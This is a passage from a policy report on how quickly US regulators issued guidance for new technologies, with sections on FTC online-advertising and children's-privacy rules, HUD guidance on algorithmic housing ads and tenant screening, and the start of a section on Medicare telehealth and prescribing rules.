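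People could sue someone for lying on a website without first defining a website, whereas the exception for age in Regulation B could not work until the Federal Reserve Board defined a sound scoring system.

The FTC brought its first internet case in 1994 and announced its next ones, a group of settlements over credit repair and work-at-home schemes, in March 1996 (Los Angeles Times, 1996). It had brought 26 by the end of 1997, according to its *Fighting Consumer Fraud*, and it brought its 100th in September 1999. In June 1998 the FTC told Congress that its strategy put law enforcement first and also included educating consumers and new online businesses.

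These cases were mostly plain fraud that would have been illegal in a newspaper too. An honest retailer could learn very little from them about where on a web page to put a restocking fee, or whether a link to the terms was enough. Section 5 also leaves out some industries, including banks, insurers and airlines. So the FTC's early enforcement meant the worst sellers faced lawsuits in the meantime, but it didn't remove the need for guidance.

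### The 2000 guidance and what it missed

FTC staff took two years to write the first guidance. The FTC's *Rules and Guides for Electronic Media Issues* dates the request for public comment to 6 May 1998, a workshop to 14 May 1999 and the staff paper to 3 May 2000. The guidance lag, measured from mass adoption in December 1998, is therefore about 17 months. That probably overstates the wait a little, since the FTC was already giving businesses informal advice. The request for comment came seven months before mass adoption, so without the optional consultation the lag could have been close to zero or negative.

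The FTC approved the staff paper by five votes to none and stressed that it set no new rules. Much of it explained how existing terms applied online. Rules about "written" ads covered text on a screen, for example, and "direct mail" included email. The rest concerned disclosures, the conditions or warnings that keep a claim from misleading people. *Dot Com Disclosures* advised advertisers to put a disclosure near the claim, on the same screen when possible. If readers had to scroll down to see it, the page should prompt them to. If it was behind a link, the label should make clear what the link led to.

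This advice was weak because it assumed a desktop screen. The FTC's *.com Disclosures* (2013), which replaced the 2000 paper, contains a mock ad for a camera that lets people watch their home over the internet but works only with a monthly plan. The ad puts the camera's price in the center column of the page and the notice about the monthly fee in the left column.

- On a desktop computer, the price and the notice are on the same screen. FTC staff thought many buyers would still miss the notice, because it was not directly under the price.
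- On a phone, the whole page shrinks until the text is too small to read. Buyers zoom in on the center column, where the price is, and the notice disappears off the left side of the screen. They can scroll down to the end without seeing it.

Staff's 2000 advice to put an unexpected fee immediately next to the price would have worked on phones too. Problems arose with disclosures that relied on being on the same screen as the claim or on a prompt to scroll down. A notice that was easy to see on a 2000 monitor could be invisible on a 2010 phone, even though the page had not changed. Staff had told advertisers to consider the default browser setting for which they designed an ad, along with other display options, but advertisers were not then designing for screens a few inches wide.

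The FTC's solution in the 2013 guidance was to put "Service plan required" beside the camera's price, with a link to the plan's prices. It accepted a link for those prices because they were complicated: $15.95 a month for one camera, $9.95 each for two and $7.95 each for three or more. The FTC also changed its advice on placing disclosures from "near, and when possible, on the same screen" to "as close as possible", and told advertisers not to use a platform on which they could not make a necessary disclosure clear.

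More detailed guidance was easier to misuse. Hunton's *FTC Seeks Public Comment on Modernizing Its Digital Deception Guidance* (2022) reports that the FTC reopened the 2013 text on 3 June 2022, partly because some companies were citing it to justify misleading practices. They wrongly claimed that they could avoid liability by putting required disclosures behind links, although staff had written in the 2013 document that it offered no safe harbor. The FTC does not appear to have published a revised version since. Its 2024 guide for online advertisers still referred readers to the 2000 paper by title, 11 years after staff had replaced it.

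### Search ads, endorsements and ads that look like articles

Search engines originally ranked pages by relevance. In 1998 GoTo.com began selling positions in its results, and by July 2001 most of the major search engines sold placement or inclusion, according to Information Today. That month Commercial Alert, a campaign group, asked the FTC to investigate seven companies for failing to label paid results as ads.

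FTC staff recommended no action against the companies, but on 27 June 2002 they wrote to search engines about what they expected. In a public reply to Commercial Alert, the FTC (2002) reasoned that people expect search results to reflect relevance, so a paid position can mislead them unless the site discloses it. The FTC had already applied this principle to older media, in cases against television shows that were really commercials and an ad that looked like an independent magazine article. Of the 12 search sites that the companies ran, 11 kept paid positions apart from the other results. The FTC considered labels such as "Sponsored Links" a step in the right direction, but "Spotlight" and "Resources" too vague.

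There was some evidence that people needed the labels. ClickZ's *The FTC and Disclosure, Part 3* describes a survey of 1,500 American internet users in the winter of 2001–02. In the survey, 87% had used a search engine, but 60% had not heard that some search engines took fees to list sites more prominently.

The letters seem to have worked only for a time. In Search Engine Land's *A Letter To The FTC Regarding Search Engine Disclosure Compliance*, a journalist who had covered search since 1996 complained that the FTC was not enforcing them. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Updates Guidance to Search Engine Industry* (2013) reports that the FTC then wrote to search companies again, citing "a decline in compliance". The 2002 guidance remained in place throughout those 11 years, but that is little indication of whether anyone followed it.

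The FTC's Endorsement Guides, which explain when celebrities, customers and others must reveal that an advertiser has paid them, existed long before the internet and had last changed in 1980. According to the National Law Review, the FTC announced a revision covering blogs and other social media on 5 October 2009, effective 1 December. The revised text, *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2009), appeared in the Federal Register on 15 October. The old Guides already applied to paid blog posts because they had never been limited to particular media, and the revision added examples that made this clear to bloggers.

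FTC staff published a plain-language brochure, *Disclosures 101 for Social Media Influencers* (2019), for people who earn money by promoting products to their followers. The Guides themselves did not change again until 2023. Kirkland & Ellis' *Federal Trade Commission Releases First Updates to Endorsement Guides in 14 Years* (2023) dates the release of the revised version to 29 June, and the FTC's *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) took effect when published on 26 July. The revised Guides define a clear disclosure as one that is difficult to miss and, online, unavoidable. In 2013, unavoidability was only one of several factors to consider.

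Online publishers also sold ads in the style of their own articles. On 22 December 2015 the FTC published an enforcement policy statement on such ads. An ad can be deceptive because its format hides that it is an ad, even if every claim about the product is true. FTC staff had applied the same principle to search results in 2002.

### Whether the FTC got faster

The table below shows the time between each new form of advertising and the guidance that covers it. The adoption dates are rougher than those for web advertising as a whole. The figures for social networks and smartphones come from Pew Research Center surveys, and the figure for article-style ads comes from a trade group of online publishers.

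| Form | First commercial use | Nearest sign of mass adoption | Guidance | From first use | From mass adoption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web ads | October 1994 | December 1998: 26% of households online | May 2000 | 5½ years | 17 months |
| Search ads | 1998 | July 2001: most major search engines | June 2002 | About 4 years | At least 11 months |
| Paid blog and social media posts | 2006 | December 2008: 35% of online adults on a social network | October 2009 | About 3 years | About 10 months |
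| Ads on smartphones | 2007 (first iPhone) | May 2011: 35% of adults own a smartphone | March 2013 | Nearly 6 years | At least 22 months |
| Online ads styled as articles | No exact date | 2013: 73% of the group's publishers sell them | December 2015 | Unknown | About 2 years or more |

The intervals shortened until 2009 and then lengthened, whichever start date is used. This is weak evidence of a trend in either direction because there are only five cases and the surveys are so uneven, but it counts against the idea that the FTC learned to respond faster.

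Procedure probably explains some of the pattern. The 2002 letters answered a complaint and needed no consultation. The 2013 rewrite went through three comment periods and a workshop, and took 22 months from when staff began seeking input in May 2011, the same month as the smartphone survey. The FTC also reviews its rules and guides only about every ten years, so guidance on a new technology can take a long time. The delay probably did less harm by then because the 2000 paper already covered the basics. In May 2000, according to Keller and Heckman's *FTC Updates Dot Com Disclosures Guidance for Digital Ads* (2013), the internet had less than 18% of the users it had in 2013.

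The FTC has a binding rule on one part of online advertising, fake reviews. It proposed the rule a day after publishing its updated Endorsement Guides (Hogan Lovells, *FTC publishes updated Endorsement Guides and proposed rule banning fake reviews*, 2023) and issued the final version in August 2024. Deceiving people with fake reviews was already illegal, but the rule allows the FTC to seek civil penalties. That mattered more after 2021, when the Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the provision the FTC had long used to recover consumers' money in deception cases allows only injunctions. In December 2025, the FTC warned companies about possible violations of the rule (Forster and Pung, *FTC Updates*, 2026).

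The FTC's leaders now prefer lawsuits to rules. The agency's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities* (2026) describes it as "a cop on the beat" and announces that it is rescinding two policy statements, on biometric information and on data breaches by health apps. The FTC has also withdrawn much of the guidance it published on its business blog under the previous chair, Lina Khan, according to Privacy + Security Academy's *FTC Privacy Enforcement in Q2 2026 and Beyond* (2026). Neither source mentions withdrawing the 2013 disclosure guidance or the Endorsement Guides. On the usual ten-year schedule, the Guides' next review would come around 2033. In the meantime, the general ban still applies to new kinds of ads, including those that make claims about AI.

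### Children's data

The ban on deception worked less well for children's privacy. A website that asks an eight-year-old for a home address, and makes no false promise about it, may not have deceived anyone. The FTC could act against GeoCities, a web-hosting company, in August 1998 because it alleged that the company had misrepresented how it used personal information, including children's. Although FTC staff had published a letter in July 1997 about a children's site, KidsCom, explaining when collecting information from children would be deceptive or unfair, the agency still asked Congress for a law.

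Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act on 21 October 1998 and gave the FTC one year to write a rule. The FTC published the rule on 3 November 1999, and it took effect on 21 April 2000. Sites that are aimed at children under 13, or that know a user is under 13, must generally get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal information. By comparison, the six agencies that wrote the home valuation rule took 14 years to write theirs.

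The rule went out of date about as quickly as the advertising guidance. The FTC published amendments on 17 January 2013, two months before it replaced the 2000 staff paper, and for similar reasons. They extended the rule to location data, photos, recordings of a child's voice, and identifiers such as cookies that can be used to track a child from site to site. The next amendments, published on 22 April 2025, require separate parental consent before a company shares a child's data with third parties for purposes such as targeted advertising, and limit how long companies can keep the data. Most companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply.

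The FTC took nearly six years to revise this binding rule, from the start of its review in 2019 to the 2025 amendments, compared with 22 months for the 2013 advertising guidance. But Congress required consent in the statute itself, so an agency cannot withdraw that protection as easily as the CFPB withdrew its circulars.

### Case dates

| | Online advertising | Children's data online |
| --- | --- | --- |
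| First commercial use | 27 October 1994 (first banner ads) | Mid-1990s; no exact date |
| Mass adoption | December 1998 (26.2% of households online) | December 1998 (stand-in: the same household figure) |
| First enforcement case | 12 September 1994 | August 1998 |
| First guidance | 3 May 2000 | July 1997 (staff letter) |
| First binding rule | None on disclosures in general; fake reviews, August 2024 | Published 3 November 1999, in force 21 April 2000 |
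| Withdrawal | 2000 paper replaced in March 2013; no known withdrawal of the 2013 version | None; rule amended in 2013 and 2025 |
| Guidance lag | About 17 months | About −17 months |
| Time in force | Nearly 13 years for the 2000 paper; over 13 years so far for the 2013 version | Over 26 years for the rule, as amended |
| Oversight gap | About 17 months, during which the FTC enforced the general ban | None |

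## Housing: targeted adverts and tenant screening

An apartment ad can be truthful and clearly labeled, which would satisfy the FTC, and still be illegal because of who doesn't see it. The Fair Housing Act bans housing discrimination by race, color, religion, sex, national origin, disability and familial status (mainly having children under 18). HUD's advertising regulation, which is older than the web, also forbids advertisers to choose media or locations that keep information about homes from part of the market. HUD published guidance on targeted online ads and on tenant screening on 29 April 2024. It withdrew the advertising guidance 17 months later, but the tenant screening guidance is not on its list of withdrawn documents.

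### How a platform keeps an ad from people

Suppose a property manager advertises a two-bedroom apartment on a social network, and Elena Garcia, who has two children and rents across town, would like to live there. She won't see the ad if the manager picks categories that leave out parents or limits it to neighborhoods far from hers. He can exclude parents without a category called "parents" by using other information as a stand-in. HUD's advertising guidance (2024) gave purchases of diapers or cribs, and the language someone speaks, as examples of stand-ins for protected traits.

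The manager can also exclude Elena without meaning to, by using a look-alike audience. He uploads a list of his current tenants, most of whom are white and childless, and asks the platform to find more people like them. The platform looks for people with similar online behavior, who will probably be mostly white and childless too.

Even if he uses neither tool and targets the whole city, the platform decides who sees the ad. Each time someone's screen has space for an ad, the platform runs an auction among the ads aimed at that person. Meta, Facebook's parent company, calculates an ad's value in the auction by multiplying the bid by the estimated chance that the person will respond, then adding a score for the ad's quality, according to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025).

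Say the manager bids $20 per click and the ad's quality score is worth 5 cents. The platform's model, trained on past clicks, predicts a 3% chance that a childless man will click and a 1% chance that Elena will. The ad is worth 65 cents for him (20 × 0.03 + 0.05) and 25 cents for her. If a shoe shop's ad is worth 40 cents for each of them, the platform shows him the apartment ad and her the shoe ad. Nobody chose to exclude her, and neither she nor the manager is likely to find out.

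Facebook began selling ads targeted by profile information in November 2007. There seems to be no survey of how many landlords used such tools, so mass adoption can't be dated directly. October 2016 can serve as a proxy, because that month the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica showed that anyone could buy a housing ad on Facebook that excluded people by ethnic category. Wide use may have come before or after that discovery.

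### From Roommates.com to the charge against Facebook

In early lawsuits over housing websites, the main obstacle for plaintiffs was Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from liability for what other people post on them. In 2008 a federal appeals court ruled that Craigslist was not liable for discriminatory housing notices written by its users. The same year, another appeals court ruled against Roommates.com, which made users state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, then used the answers to match them. The court held that Section 230 did not protect the site because it had required the information itself. Roommates.com won in 2012, when the court decided that the Fair Housing Act does not cover the choice of someone to share a home with.

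Facebook fell between these two cases because it didn't write the ads but did supply the categories. It argued that its advertisers were "wholly responsible for deciding where, how, and when to publish their ads". After ProPublica's test, Facebook banned some attributes for housing ads, but *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019) notes that advertisers could get the same result with other attributes. In a 2019 settlement with private plaintiffs, including the National Fair Housing Alliance, Facebook agreed to remove age, gender and some location targeting from ads for housing, jobs and credit.

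HUD charged Facebook with violating the Act in March 2019, about two years and five months after ProPublica's test. It accused the company of "encouraging, enabling, and causing" discrimination. Facebook replied that HUD had "no evidence" that the company's delivery system played a part.

### What the delivery experiments found

Ali and colleagues published such evidence the next month. They had spent over $8,500 on hundreds of ads, which were shown millions of times in total. Facebook told advertisers roughly where viewers lived but not their race. The researchers therefore built audiences from North Carolina's voter records, with white voters from some areas and Black voters from others, so that a viewer's location revealed their race. They ran each housing ad twice, swapping the areas the second time, so that local tastes would not be mistaken for racial differences.

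The ads offered homes to rent or to buy, some cheap and some luxurious. They ran simultaneously for 12 hours with the same bidding strategy and target audiences, alongside a neutral ad that linked to Google. About 73% of the people who saw the luxury rental ads were Black, compared with 51% for cheap houses for sale. The neutral ad's audience was also close to 73% Black, so the ads for cheap houses for sale had an unusually low share of Black viewers.

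The same team tested when the sorting happens. They made pictures aimed at men or at women 98% transparent, so that viewers saw only a white square. When they targeted all American users, the "male" images still went to audiences that were about 60% men, and the "female" images to audiences that were about 45% men. Viewers' reactions can't explain this difference, so software had probably classified the images before anyone clicked. The audience for the same ad also changed with the advertiser's budget, from over 55% men on a very low budget to under 45% on a high one, because a low bidder loses the auctions for people whom other advertisers value more.

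The experiment was a good answer to the claim of "no evidence", because the ads competed for the same people at the same time and should have reached similar audiences without some sorting by content. It also showed that removing targeting categories, which Facebook had just agreed to do, would not solve the problem. But a few ads in one state can't show how landlords' ads in general reach people, and the researchers could not tell which features of the housing ads caused the difference in audiences.

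### The settlement with Meta

The Justice Department took over HUD's charge and settled with Meta in June 2022. Meta agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System. For each housing ad, the system breaks down the ad's views by sex and by estimated race, and compares each breakdown with the same breakdown for all the ads the eligible audience saw in the previous 30 days. The variance is half the sum of the absolute differences.

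| Group | Share of the eligible audience's views | Share of this ad's views | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 40% | 57% | 17 points |
| Black | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| Hispanic | 20% | 15% | 5 points |
| Other | 10% | 8% | 2 points |

The differences in this invented case add up to 34 points, and the variance is half that, or 17%. Meta would therefore have to move 17% of the views from one group to another to make the two breakdowns match.

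When the variance is too high, the system adjusts the advertiser's bids. It predicts which adjustments will bring the audience closer to the target, without receiving Elena's ethnicity. If it doubled the manager's $20 bid for her, the ad would be worth 45 cents and would beat the shoe shop's.

Among housing ads with at least 1,000 views, the variance by estimated race must be at most 10% for 81% of ads and at most 5% for 61%. The targets for sex are stricter, at 91.7% and 84.5% of ads. An outside reviewer, whom Meta pays and the Justice Department must accept, checks the results every four months using totals that Meta supplies, without access to its internal data.

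Imana and colleagues ran pairs of identical ads, one with the system and one without. The system did reduce the variance. It also raised the cost of reaching each person, so a landlord with a fixed budget reached fewer people. The researchers found three weaknesses in the settlement's terms:

- The targets count views, so Meta could meet them by showing an ad several times to the same few people.
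- Meta could meet them by showing an ad less to the overrepresented group, with no gain for anyone else.
- An ad with 1,000 views counts as much as one with a million, so Meta could concentrate on small advertisers.

The terms allow these things, but the paper doesn't establish that Meta does all of them. The higher cost was avoidable. When the researchers split an ad's budget between groups themselves, they reached more people in every group for less money than Meta's system did.

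The settlement bound only Meta. Other platforms, and landlords who advertised on them, still had no guidance from HUD.

### How screening companies turn records into a recommendation

Suppose Elena hears about the apartment from a friend and applies. The manager sends her details to a screening company, whose software matches them to records in many databases and produces a report. The landlord, the company or both set the standards, depending on the service. An invented report on her might look like this.

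| Record | Standard | Elena's result | What the report leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credit score | Over 700 | 640: fail | She has always paid her rent on time |
| Eviction cases | None in seven years | One: fail | She won the case |
| Criminal records | None in seven years | One: fail | The record belongs to another E. Garcia |

The manager may see only the word "decline". HUD's tenant screening guidance (2024) described how each of these failures can happen. Credit scores generally leave out rent payments, and HUD knew of no study showing that the scores predict who will be a good tenant. Companies often report eviction cases whatever the outcome. Software also confuses people with similar names, more often when their last names are common among Hispanic, Asian or Black people.

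A minimum credit score of 700 also affects racial and ethnic groups very differently. In August 2021 the median score was 727 for white people, 667 for Hispanic people, 627 for Black people and 612 for Native Americans, so more than half of the people in each of the last three groups would have failed.

Landlords almost always screen applicants in some way, according to *HUD Issues Guidance to Curb Potentially Discriminatory Tenant Screening Practices* (2024), a memo from the National Low Income Housing Coalition. HUD counted hundreds of screening companies with revenue of about $1 billion a year. It also said that the vast majority of landlords check credit, citing a survey of independent landlords by the credit bureau TransUnion, last updated in August 2017. More than a quarter of landlords must have been screening applicants well before that date. It is unknown how many screening companies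 use machine learning, because they reveal little about their software.

### Criminal records guidance and the lawsuits

HUD first dealt with part of the problem in 2016, when its lawyers published guidance on criminal records. Arrest and conviction rates differ by race, so a landlord who rejects everyone with a record can break the law without intending to discriminate. The guidance concerned landlords' policies and had little to do with software. HUD's *Implementation of OGC Guidance on Application of FHA Standards* (June 2022) followed it up and noted that the standards could apply to screening companies.

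The central question in the lawsuits was whether a screening company could be liable at all. In *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic*, a mother wanted her disabled son to move in with her. CoreLogic's software reported a disqualifying record, a shoplifting charge that prosecutors had dropped. A federal judge ruled in 2019 that the Fair Housing Act could cover the company. After a trial, the court held in July 2023 that the plaintiffs had not proved that CoreLogic, rather than the landlord, had made the apartment unavailable. An appeal followed.

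Six days after that decision, a federal judge in Massachusetts let *Louis v. SafeRent* go ahead. The plaintiffs, applicants with housing vouchers that pay much of the rent, argued that SafeRent's score relied on credit history and ignored the vouchers. SafeRent settled in November 2024 for about $2.3 million. The two rulings are compatible if liability depends on who sets the screening standard. CoreLogic's customer chose which records would count against an applicant, whereas SafeRent designed its own score.

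### The two documents of April 2024

HUD dated both guidance documents 29 April 2024, the first working day after the 180-day deadline set by President Biden's October 2023 order on AI. HUD (2024) announced them on 2 May. Lawyers at Troutman Pepper thought the advertising document was probably HUD's first guidance on the subject since the dispute with Facebook began about five years earlier.

Both documents covered deliberate discrimination, including the use of a stand-in for a protected trait, and unintended discrimination. For unintended discrimination, HUD applied much the same effects test that lenders faced at the time. Its recommendations differed by audience.

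| Addressee | Main recommendations |
| --- | --- |
| Landlords | Publish the screening policy; decide each application independently of the report's recommendation; tell rejected applicants exactly which standard they missed; let them dispute it |
| Screening companies | Apply the landlord's policy instead of setting it; give the details behind a "decline"; never match records by name alone; test models for discriminatory effects |
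| Housing advertisers | Tell the platform that an ad is for housing; check who is on the list behind a look-alike audience; monitor who sees the ad where possible |
| Advertising platforms | Run housing ads through a separate process; remove categories that stand in for protected traits; test delivery with pairs of equivalent ads; don't charge more to reach a protected group |

Under these recommendations, Elena would have received the report and the standards behind it. She could have shown that she won the eviction case and that the criminal record was someone else's. The manager would then have had to make his own decision about her credit score.

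Consumer groups welcomed the screening guidance, but a landlords' association was more wary. In *HUD Issues Guidance on Screening Tenants under the Fair Housing Act*, Rau reported attorneys' advice that the guidance might as well be binding, because judges would refer to it.

The advertising document met stronger objections. Industry lawyers wrote on the law blog Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor that the document went much further than anything HUD or another regulator had issued. They thought it unrealistic to hold marketing models to the same standard as lending models, because an advertiser knows very little about someone who hasn't applied. They also doubted that housing providers could ensure that all protected groups saw adverts equally, or even test whether they did.

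This objection is fair to a landlord with one apartment, who cannot learn the race of the people who saw the ad. It is much weaker for platforms, because Ali and colleagues had tested ad delivery from the outside for a few thousand dollars, using much the same method as the paired ads that HUD recommended to platforms.

### The withdrawal

HUD withdrew the advertising guidance with effect from 17 September 2025, after about 17 months. The Federal Register carried the notice more than six months later, on 6 April 2026. HUD's *Notification of Withdrawal of Fair Housing and Equal Opportunity Guidance Documents* (2026) lists eight documents, including the 2022 memo on criminal records. HUD explained that it was withdrawing any guidance that failed at least one of three criteria:

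- A statute requires the guidance.
- Its interpretation is consistent with the relevant statute or regulation.
- It reduces compliance burdens.

The notice doesn't link each document to the criteria it failed, so HUD never identified what was wrong with the advertising guidance. The first criterion alone would have ruled it out, because an executive order had called for the guidance and no statute did. Very little guidance could meet that criterion.

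The tenant screening guidance of 29 April 2024 is not on the list. It was also missing from the list in HUD's September 2025 memo, as reported by LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit providers of services for older people. That earlier list had nine entries and was "not necessarily final". The screening guidance seems to fail the first criterion too, but HUD is still reviewing its other guidance and may not have reached it. The April 2026 notice leaves it formally in force, but a landlord would be unwise to count on HUD applying it.

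Like the CFPB four months earlier, HUD did not consider firms' reliance on the documents a reason to keep them. According to *The HUD Administration One Year Review*, an article by the law firm Offit Kurman, many in the industry had relied on them heavily and modeled their compliance programs on them. HUD seems to have accepted that firms had followed them. It encouraged anyone whose conduct had matched the old guidance but may have violated the Act to correct it, and promised to take this into account when deciding how to pursue violations.

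On 17 September 2026, exactly a year after the withdrawal took effect, 14 state attorneys general issued guidance stating that federal and state civil rights laws remain enforceable, including in housing. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026) praised the attorneys general and criticized the administration's move against the 50-year-old legal standard on discriminatory effects. NFHA's annual survey of the field, the *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026), describes 2025 as "The Year of Institutional Adoption and Deregulation" for AI in housing.

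### What still binds landlords and platforms

The Fair Housing Act is unchanged, and people can sue under it within two years of the alleged discrimination, whatever HUD does. In 2015 the Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* that the Act covers unintentional discriminatory effects. HUD can change its own regulation but can't overrule the court, so claims over such effects are more secure in housing than in lending. Section 230 has also become a weaker defense. In *Vargas v. Facebook*, an appeals court held in 2023 that it did not protect Facebook from a housing discrimination claim about its own targeting tools. State and local laws also apply, and many are broader than the federal Act.

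Enforcement is less certain. Offit Kurman expects HUD to concentrate on clear violations and intentional discrimination. That would leave out most exclusion through look-alike audiences and delivery algorithms, which is usually unintentional. Private groups could take up some of these cases, but their funding is in dispute. In a letter published by Rep. Al Green's office (2026), members of Congress wrote that local fair housing organizations handle over 74% of housing discrimination complaints. They objected to HUD's July 2026 plan, which a federal court had temporarily blocked, to change the grants that support these groups.

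### Case dates

| | Targeted housing ads | Tenant screening |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First commercial use | November 2007 (Facebook's targeted ads) | No exact date |
| Mass adoption | No usage figure; stand-in October 2016 (ProPublica's test) | August 2017 at the latest (stand-in: most independent landlords check credit) |
| First major case | March 2019 (HUD's charge against Facebook) | 2018 (private suit against CoreLogic) |
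| First guidance | 29 April 2024 | 29 April 2024; 2016 on criminal records only |
| First binding rule | None on targeting; the general advertising regulation applies | None |
| Withdrawal | 17 September 2025 | None listed as of April 2026 |
| Guidance lag | About seven and a half years from the stand-in date | At least six and a half years |
| Time in force | About 17 months | At least 23 months |
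| Oversight gap | October 2016 to April 2024, and again since September 2025 | August 2017 or earlier to April 2024, except on criminal records |

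## Health care: telehealth

Telehealth, meaning medical care by video or telephone, often needed regulators' permission, unlike Facebook's targeted housing ads, which HUD could only react to. Federal law kept Medicare from covering most telehealth and barred much remote prescribing until March 2020, when officials lifted the restrictions within days.

A doctor who treats patients remotely depends on three authorities. Medicare, the federal health insurance program for people over 65 and some younger people with disabilities, decides whether to pay. The medical board in the patient's state decides who may practice there. The DEA decides whether the doctor may prescribe controlled drugs, such as opioids, stimulants and sedatives, to someone she has never examined in person.

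Suppose Ruth Miller is 72, lives in a city and has nerve pain. She wants to see a neurologist in a neighboring state by video from home, and the neurologist wants to prescribe pregabalin, a controlled painkiller.

| | February 2020 | April 2020 | January 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does Medicare pay? | No: Ruth is at home and in a city | Yes | Yes, until the end of 2027 |
| May the neurologist treat her? | Only with a license from Ruth's state | Yes in most states, under temporary waivers | Only with a license from Ruth's state |
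| May the neurologist prescribe without an in-person examination? | No | Yes | Yes, but from mid-August only with a new DEA registration or a pending application for one |

### Payment: Medicare's rules from 1997 to 2020

The Balanced Budget Act of 1997 was the first law to require Medicare to pay for remote consultations. The Health Care Financing Administration (HCFA, now CMS), which ran Medicare, published its draft rule on 22 June 1998 as *Medicare Program; Payment for Teleconsultations in Rural Health Professional Shortage Areas* (1998). Payment began on 1 January 1999. That month HCFA sent its contractors billing instructions, which it reissued a year later as *Payment for Teleconsultations in Rural Health Professional Shortage Areas* (2000).

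Medicare's payment conditions were so tight that by May 2000 it had paid for only about 200 consultations, according to *Reimbursement/Legislative Update* (2000). The patient had to live in a rural area with an official shortage of health professionals. The referring doctor or one of their employees had to present the patient to the specialist on screen. The specialist kept 75% of the fee and the referring doctor got the rest.

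A University of Missouri survey of 20 telehealth networks found 563 Medicare cases in the first half of 1999, of which about 141 met the rural condition. An eligible person presented the patient in only 7% of all the networks' consultations, usually because a nurse did it instead. If the two conditions were unrelated, about ten of the 563 cases met both. Some of those would still have failed, because 16 of the 20 network directors reported that their specialists would not accept 75% of the normal fee.

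Cost was the main obstacle to looser rules. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that bills to expand payment could cost as much as $1 billion, but it had little data, probably in part because Medicare had paid for so few consultations. In December 2000 Congress dropped the presenter and fee-splitting conditions and extended eligibility to counties outside metropolitan areas, effective 1 October 2001, as *Payment and ehealth* describes. Patients still had to live in an eligible area and travel to a clinic or hospital for the video call.

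Telehealth use grew quickly from almost nothing. MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare payment, counted about 68,000 people who used telehealth through traditional Medicare in 2014 (*Telehealth services and the Medicare program*, 2016). For 2016, MedPAC (2018) counted 108,000 and CMS almost 90,000. On either count, that was fewer than one patient in 300.

In *Information on Medicare Telehealth* (2018), CMS told Congress that the greatest barrier to telehealth use appeared to be Medicare's limits on the patient's location, which had to be in certain rural areas and could not be the home. If doctors had moved 1% of in-person visits to video, telehealth use would have risen thirteenfold. CMS could add services to the list that Medicare covered, and did so most years, but the location limits were in the statute, and CMS could waive them only in trials of new payment models.

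### The natural experiment of March 2020

The government declared a public health emergency over COVID-19 on 31 January 2020. On 17 March, CMS announced that Medicare would temporarily pay for telehealth in cities as well as rural areas, and in patients' homes. The waivers eventually covered 140 more services, more types of provider, and some telephone calls without video. *Medicare Beneficiaries' Use of Telehealth in 2020* (Samson, Tarazi and colleagues, 2021) compared traditional Medicare claims before and after the waivers.

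| Traditional Medicare | 2019 | 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Telehealth visits | 840,000 | 52.7 million |
| In-person visits | 1.1 billion | 936.3 million |
| Telehealth share of mental health specialists' visits | 1.0% | 38.1% |
| Telehealth share of primary care visits | 0.1% | 8.3% |
| Telehealth share of other specialists' visits | 0.02% | 2.6% |

Telehealth visits rose 63-fold, and those with primary care doctors rose from about 12,000 a week before the pandemic to about a million a week in April. Patients were at home for 92% of the year's telehealth visits, which the old rules did not allow.

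The technology must have been ready for telehealth to grow so fast. But these counts don't show how much of the growth came from the waivers and how much from the pandemic, which made people afraid to visit a clinic. In-person primary care visits fell from nearly 7 million a week to about 3 million over the same period. Private insurers, which were not bound by Medicare's location limits, saw a similar jump in telehealth. FAIR Health, a nonprofit that collects private insurance claims, found that telehealth rose from 0.15% of claim lines in April 2019 to 13% in April 2020. Patients' and doctors' habits had clearly been holding telehealth back too.

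A better test of the rules came when the waivers lapsed on 30 September 2025, just before a government shutdown. Over the next 17 days, telehealth visits in traditional Medicare fell by 24%, according to an analysis of electronic medical records cited in the DEA's *Fourth Temporary Extension of COVID-19 Telemedicine Flexibilities for Prescription of Controlled Medications* (2025). In several states, including Florida and New York, they fell by nearly 40% or more. No pandemic was driving demand that autumn, so payment rules clearly affect telehealth use. A permanent end to the waivers would probably cause a larger fall, because some doctors probably kept offering telehealth during the lapse in the hope that Congress would pay them later.

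Congress restored the waivers that November, let them lapse again at the end of January 2026, and then renewed them until 31 December 2027. President Trump signed the extension on 3 February, according to Palma's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2026*. It also covers the days of the lapse, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Rural Health's *Medicare Telehealth Waivers Extended Through 2027*.

### Licensing: the state medical boards

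U.S. states license doctors, and a doctor who treats a patient by video generally needs a license from the state where the patient is. State medical boards set their own policies, but their national association, the Federation of State Medical Boards, publishes model policies they can adopt. In 1996 it proposed a special license for doctors who treat patients across state lines, but few states adopted it.

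The Federation's model policy on telemedicine followed in April 2014. It let a doctor begin a relationship with a new patient by video if the care met the same standard as in person, and it rejected prescriptions based only on an online questionnaire. It kept the rule that doctors must be licensed where the patient is. Its definition of telemedicine generally left out telephone calls, which Medicare started paying for six years later. The Federation replaced the policy in 2022.

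Some boards were stricter. In 2015 the Texas Medical Board adopted a rule that generally required doctors to meet patients in person before prescribing remotely. Teladoc, a telehealth company, sued under antitrust law, and a federal judge blocked the rule. The state legislature ended the dispute in 2017 by removing the requirement.

Nearly every state relaxed its licensing rules for out-of-state doctors in 2020, but most of those waivers ended with the state's emergency. The Interstate Medical Licensure Compact, which has issued licenses since 2017, is a more lasting change, and most states have joined it. The compact makes it faster to get a license in each member state, but doctors still need a separate license for each one, so Ruth's neurologist would need five licenses to treat patients in five states.

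### Prescribing: the Ryan Haight Act and the special registration

Ryan Haight was 18 when he died from an overdose of Vicodin, an opioid painkiller he had obtained from an online pharmacy. The doctor who prescribed it had never examined him. The Ryan Haight Act of October 2008 generally requires at least one in-person evaluation before a doctor prescribes a controlled drug over the internet. After that, the doctor can prescribe remotely to the same patient indefinitely, even for a different complaint.

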